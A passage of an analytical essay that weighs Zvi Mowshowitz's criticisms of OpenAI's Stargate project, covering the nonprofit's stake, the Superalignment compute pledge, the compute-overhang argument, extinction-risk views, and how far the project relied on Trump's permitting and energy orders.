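Whether he is right depends mostly on how likely OpenAI was to become extremely valuable. In the invented example above, the nonprofit starts with 85% of the expected value, so exchanging that for 26% costs it $590 billion. If the $10 trillion outcome is much less likely and a modest success much more likely, the nonprofit's old claim is worth less, and 26% could be a fair or even generous price. The Economist had also reported in 2023 that OpenAI would raise the limits on returns by 20% a year from 2025, which would have reduced the nonprofit's share even without a restructuring. The charge is therefore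 strongest for people who share OpenAI's stated expectations. It is awkward for OpenAI to tell investors that it may build the most valuable technology ever made while assuring the public that a quarter of the company compensates the nonprofit for giving up its claim to the upside.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, which was given four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never given it close to 20%.

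That July, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. Altman replied publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the company. Although OpenAI had originally pledged a share of a fixed stock of compute to one team for one problem, Altman was now describing a share of all its compute for anything the company counted as safety.

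Under the 2023 wording, Stargate adds nothing to the pledge, because OpenAI had not secured that compute in July 2023. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the largest training runs, a fifth of the July 2023 stock would have been only 2.5% of the total by January 2025. But under Altman's 2024 wording, safety work should also get a fifth of Stargate, or about $100 billion of the planned spending.

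Harlan Stewart, whose timeline of the pledge Mowshowitz quotes, asked whether OpenAI would finally set aside 20% of the new compute. Another commenter asked Roon, an OpenAI employee, to push for it, and Roon answered that he worked on the alignment team and would do his part. Mowshowitz wrote, "So that's a no, then." He believed Roon would try but did not expect "anything like 20%".

OpenAI and its partners did not mention safety research in the Stargate announcement, and OpenAI is not known to have since published figures showing how much compute safety work receives. Mowshowitz's prediction is plausible but unconfirmed. It would be hard to check even with such figures, because the wording is broad enough for OpenAI to count routine testing of a commercial product toward the 20%.

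### The compute overhang

Near the end of his post, Mowshowitz recalls that Altman used to say "we have to build AGI now" because he worried about a compute overhang, and adds only "Yes, well."

Altman's actual argument, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), was milder. Chips get cheaper and more plentiful every year. If researchers held off and discovered how to build AGI in, say, 2040, they could immediately run it on a huge stock of existing hardware, and its abilities might leap ahead before anyone could react. If they reached AGI early, while compute was scarce, each further advance would have to wait for new data centers, giving society time to adapt. Many people at OpenAI therefore thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly.

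The charge is that Altman thought scarce compute made AGI safer, yet was now raising $500 billion to make it less scarce. The best reply is that an overhang consists of unused compute, and OpenAI meant to use Stargate's as fast as its partners built it. Events support this reply. According to Herrera, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was still saying in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply, so there was no great stock of idle chips that a discovery could put to use.

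That answers the charge as Mowshowitz put it, but it doesn't save Altman's argument. If someone found a much better way to train or run AI, a company could take compute away from its chatbot customers within days, so a sudden jump is still possible even when all the chips are in use. Altman's case for starting early also assumed that hardware would accumulate whatever AI companies did. By 2025 those companies were the main reason anyone was building it, so racing to use up compute made little sense as a safety measure.

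Mowshowitz could have chosen a better passage from the same essay, the one where Altman wrote that the leading AI projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. Stargate is much harder to reconcile with that passage than with the one Mowshowitz chose.

### Almost no margin

Mowshowitz names Stargate, the nationalistic talk about AI "from all sides" (he includes OpenAI's rival Anthropic), and the strong new models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as reasons one could despair. Unless something changes, he expects companies to move as fast as they can to build AI that surpasses people at every mental task, and people to then put it "in charge of everything". He thinks there will be "essentially zero margin" for error, and that by default everyone dies.

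Stargate showed that one leading company wanted to scale as fast as money allowed, that its partners would help, and that nobody on the White House stage proposed to wait. It was not evidence about whether superhuman AI would kill people by default. Mowshowitz already believed it would, and he did not argue for that in the post.

Mowshowitz's pessimism is also in tension with his own view that Stargate was not a major change and that forecasts already included the spending. If so, the announcement should barely have changed his estimate of humanity's chances. Most likely, he was reacting to a week in which a hoped-for slowdown became harder to imagine, which is a reason for gloom but only a small piece of new evidence.

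People who reject his view of the risk dispute different parts of it. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute that catastrophe is the default. They expect AI to be easier to train into good behavior than people are, because developers can inspect and adjust everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), object more to the idea that people will put AI in charge. They expect institutions to adopt AI over decades and to keep control of important decisions because they have good reasons to. On either view, $500 billion of data centers might be a bad investment or strain the power grid without making extinction more likely.

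Mowshowitz writes that he has hope, "in a technical sense", that solutions to the safety problem exist. He allows that the technical obstacles may be quite solvable, but says that going this fast would get everyone killed anyway. On this view, the speed of the buildout matters a good deal, because safety researchers can use a solution only if they find it before the data centers are ready.

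## Did the project depend on Trump, and how close did it bring OpenAI to the government?

Private companies were to pay for Stargate, and Crusoe had been building at Abilene, Texas, since June 2024. Even so, Altman told Trump at the White House, "We couldn't do this without you, Mr President." Trump called the project a declaration of confidence in America's potential "under a new president". According to the Associated Press's *Trump highlights partnership investing $500 billion in AI* (2025), the White House presented the Texas construction as work that Stargate was about to start.

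Mowshowitz quotes several people who objected to Altman's remark. The journalist Shakeel Hashim called it a "brazen, brazen lie", since construction had started long before. Dylan Matthews, another journalist, thought Altman's conduct had vindicated the OpenAI board, which briefly fired him in November 2023 for not being candid with it. Peter Wildeford recalled that Trump, in his first term, had often announced infrastructure projects that were already in progress.

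The chronology supports them. GZERO Media noted news reports that the deal had been in the works for months. The Japan Times (2025) described a 25-minute phone call, days before the inauguration, in which Altman told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during his term. Altman said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal for data centers to get there before China. He and his partners then timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit. A completed deal would have needed nothing from Trump as president, but this one wasn't really complete, since Son was still working out how to pay for it in February. Altman seems to have adjusted what he told Trump on each occasion to make a better story.

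### Demand, money and permission

Mowshowitz agrees with Matthews about Altman's honesty, but he thinks a flatterer can be right by accident. He says the project, at this size, depended "a substantial amount" on Trump being president instead of Kamala Harris.

Mowshowitz argues that building AI infrastructure in America takes demand, money and permission. In his view, OpenAI had the demand, and the money was there or at least "in the mail". Permission had been missing, but with Trump in office it was "maybe" there. As evidence he cites orders Trump had already signed, which he says exempted power plants and transmission lines from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). That law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, including many permits, before they act. He had also mentioned "widespread NEPA exemptions" in *AI #100*.

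Trump signed two relevant orders on January 20, and neither contains such an exemption. In *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), he told agencies to use their existing emergency powers to speed up energy projects. He defined electricity generation to include transmission and called for emergency procedures under the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, but did not mention NEPA. In *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), he gave the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, 30 days to propose rescinding the council's regulations on how agencies apply NEPA. The council removed them through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026. NEPA itself stayed in force, because a president can't repeal a statute by order.

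Energy specialists said at the time that Trump's energy orders had limited force. Kaufmann's *What is and isn’t in Trump’s National Energy Emergency Order* quotes Keith Martin, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, who called them "press releases on fancier paper". Karen Wayland, who runs the GridWise Alliance, said the president had no power to simply declare every stalled power line approved. Trump also left wind and solar out of his definition of energy, an odd omission for someone who wants as much electricity as possible.

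Mowshowitz treated instructions to agencies as if they were finished exemptions. He has long wanted to reform NEPA, which may have made him quick to believe that someone had done it. The mistake doesn't defeat his argument, because he also expected future help, and a developer planning a site for 2028 cares more about how the rules are likely to change than about what they are now.

### What Biden had already offered

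The comparison with Harris is harder for him. On January 14, six days before leaving office, Joe Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Fortune (2025) cited the order and the Stargate launch as signs that both administrations cared about the same thing. Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to each find, if possible, at least three federal sites they could lease for the largest AI data centers. Agencies were to try to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025, and the data centers were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. Outside the federal sites, he told permitting agencies to assign staff to AI projects and asked the Army Corps of Engineers to develop general permits for data centers.

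Biden attached many conditions to the leases. A company would have to:

- procure enough new clean power to match its electricity use hour by hour
- pay for the environmental reviews and any new transmission lines
- cooperate with the government's AI Safety Institute on testing its models
- buy an appropriate share of its advanced chips from American factories, or plan to qualify such chips for use
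- plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups

Agencies would also weigh an applicant's labor standards when choosing among bids.

Mowshowitz calls conditions like these "everything bagel requirements", meaning that officials attach every other goal they care about to a project. He is right that OpenAI could expect fewer of them under Trump, and that could help a company in a hurry a lot. This is a better argument than the one about exemptions. But Biden's conditions applied to companies that wanted federal land, and Stargate's first site didn't need any.

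### What Abilene needed

A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2025) describes the third building at Abilene as privately funded, on private land and for private use. The site's gas-fired power plant needed air permits, which the developers got from the state of Texas in 2024, while Biden was president. Cleanview, an energy analytics firm, used satellite images to date the start of construction on the turbines to December 2024.

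These permits were easy to get. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners...* explains that Texas offers small polluters minor permits that require no environmental study, public notice or comment period. Abilene's developers used them for 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators, which together may emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the plant, learned of the project only after construction had begun.

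The Abilene project already had permission before Trump took office, but a friendly president could still help protect it from regulatory challenges. Bruce Buckheit, a former enforcement chief at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Floodlight that the developers should have sought one permit for the whole plant, and that starting with minor permits may violate EPA policy. In 2025 they applied for their first major permit, to add 41 turbines. A hostile administration might have challenged this sequence of permits. One of Mowshowitz's readers made the same point about government support in January 2025, suggesting that without it the builders could be blocked to protect an endangered newt.

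A president can do less to protect a project from local opposition. Just Security noted at the time that some communities had resisted data centers over their water and electricity use, and doubted whether the administration could overcome that resistance.

### Son's rising number

Mowshowitz's other reason for crediting Trump is a story Son told at the launch. Son said he had visited Trump in December to celebrate his victory and promised to invest $100 billion. Trump told him to go for $200 billion, and Son had now returned with $500 billion. "We wouldn't have decided this unless you won," Son said. Mowshowitz concedes that Son would have praised the new president anyway, but he "totally" believes the story. He thinks Trump showed "Grade-A handling" of Son by telling a man who thinks big that he wasn't thinking big enough, and that this plausibly created a lot of investment.

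The conversation may well have happened, but it's less clear what it created. The founders said they would begin deploying $100 billion immediately, the sum Son had named before Trump pushed him. They said only that they intended to invest the rest, so if Trump's urging added anything, it added to the part nobody had promised. SoftBank then supplied little of the money, and OpenAI got most of its compute through companies Trump hadn't pushed. A reader of Mowshowitz's post suspected that Trump had mainly pushed the founders to name a bigger number than Biden's, and added that hardly anyone would jeer decades later if the founders had spent "only" $300 billion.

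This supports a weaker claim than "a substantial amount". Trump probably made the founders more confident about building quickly after Abilene, and he certainly made the announcement larger. There is little reason to think Harris would have stopped the project or that its first site depended on Trump.

### Flattery, jobs and vaccines

Altman had once been serious about opposing Trump. Mowshowitz recalls that Altman wrote of a "new project to stop Trump" and congratulated the investor Reid Hoffman for helping to keep Trump out of power. On January 22, 2025, Altman posted that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him". He wished he had done more of his own thinking and predicted that Trump would be incredible for the country in many ways. Mowshowitz says readers can guess what he thinks Altman saw. He cites a maxim that sucking up to the boss never hurts, and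 says it is definitely true with Trump.

Trump promised that Stargate would create 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". Mowshowitz presumes this was false, and points out that a project able to hire so fast must have been under way for a long time, which undercuts Trump's claim to credit. The number is also hard to believe because the third building at Abilene was a $292 million job that would take a year, and construction was not due to start until March.

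The economist Samuel Hammond mocked the idea of spending over ten times the Manhattan Project's budget on digital brains that outdo human ones and, "oh, by the way", creating good American jobs. The two can go together because, as another commentator put it, the project may lead to mass unemployment but provide great jobs in the meantime. Mowshowitz objects to the emphasis on jobs, since politicians who talk about construction work have avoided the question of what the machines are for.

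Mowshowitz was kinder about the medical claims. Hammond thought Trump saw superhuman AI as merely a way to cure diseases, and found Altman's hesitation before answering a question on the subject revealing. Mowshowitz thought Trump was selling the project by its most attractive benefit, which is real, and that Altman was trying to be precise.

Ellison went furthest, promising that AI would design a vaccine against each person's cancer and that robots would make it in 48 hours. In *AI #100*, Mowshowitz thought the design and manufacturing were probably solvable, but he again worried about permission, since regulators might be the real obstacle. He also objected to calling the vaccine "the promise of AI", because an AI that could do this could do so much else.

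Some of Trump's supporters were outraged that Ellison's vaccines would use mRNA, the technology behind the best-known Covid vaccines. But in half an hour of questions after the announcement, only one reporter asked about the project, according to a post Mowshowitz quotes. He found that strange even for people who don't worry about extinction, since companies had just announced a $500 billion investment in AGI.

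### The rule against convenient arguments

People who fear AI could have used the backlash to tell vaccine opponents that AI was a plot to inject them, and perhaps gained millions of allies. Mowshowitz predicted, and hoped, that they would not. He wrote that they could play politics but should care whether their arguments are true "rather than treating them as soldiers for a cause". He accused many on the other side of not caring, citing the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He gives no examples in the post, so a reader who didn't follow that fight can't check the accusation from the post alone.

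Yudkowsky's version is ruder. He thinks Trump's supporters are tired of being lied to and would rather someone call their view lunacy and then propose an alliance than pretend to agree. He considers this more respectful and expects it to work better.

One reader disagreed about how flattery works, arguing that it is partly meant to be seen through. Members of the inner circle all know the praise is insincere, and their shared silence about it marks them as members. They smile and carry on even when outsiders complain.

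Altman's success is decent evidence against the tactical half of the rule, the claim that flattery fails because its target notices. Trump's aides could easily have found Altman's old posts, and Altman got his launch anyway. The other half of the rule still holds. OpenAI can prosper with a president who doubts its sincerity, but people who warn of a danger that nobody can yet observe need to be believed, and they would lose that trust by endorsing nonsense about vaccines.

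### How close was the tie?

In January 2025, OpenAI got a presidential launch for Stargate and a promise of help with electricity. Clark (2025) reported that Trump linked his energy orders to data centers at the event. Trump also promised emergency declarations so that Stargate could generate its own electricity. The project got no federal money. The government had paid for and run the Manhattan Project, and Mowshowitz thought Stargate did not merit that name.

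Justin Amash, a former congressman with libertarian views, wrote that a "U.S. government-announced partnership of megacorporations" to harness AGI sounded like a dystopian nightmare, and suggested a pause. Mowshowitz liked the suggestion. GZERO Media reported that Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University worried OpenAI could use its control over the operation of Stargate's data centers to favor itself, even if other AI developers could use them.

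The launch also tested Trump's relationship with Musk, who had just said that the project's founders lacked the money. Politico, as quoted by Semafor, called this an "early break" between the two men. Mowshowitz guessed that it would not hurt Musk's position much in the long run, because Trump knows what it is like to hold a grudge, but warned that he could easily be wrong. He was right about this quarrel. Musk kept his government role until the end of May, and he and Trump fell out publicly in June over a tax and spending bill.

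Later events brought OpenAI closer to the government, first abroad. In May 2025, a week after Trump visited Abu Dhabi, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 would build there. Nvidia needed American export licenses to supply the chips. In his last days in office, Biden had issued regulations capping such exports to most countries. Trump at first left them in place but withdrew them that May. The permission argument fits Abu Dhabi much better than Texas, because the US government could refuse the export licenses.

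In July 2025, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centers. He told agencies to look for ways to excuse these projects from full NEPA reviews, and revoked Biden's order of January 14. The July order was much closer to what Mowshowitz had described in January as already signed, and it matched his forecast of more support. Trump also told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for such projects, possibly including loan guarantees. Biden had already asked agencies whether they could use their loan programs for data centers on federal land.

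OpenAI reached the limits of this goodwill in November 2025, when its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government might guarantee the loans that pay for AI chips and data centers. She withdrew the remark within hours. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. But in late October the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, which would have been another form of public support for the buildout.
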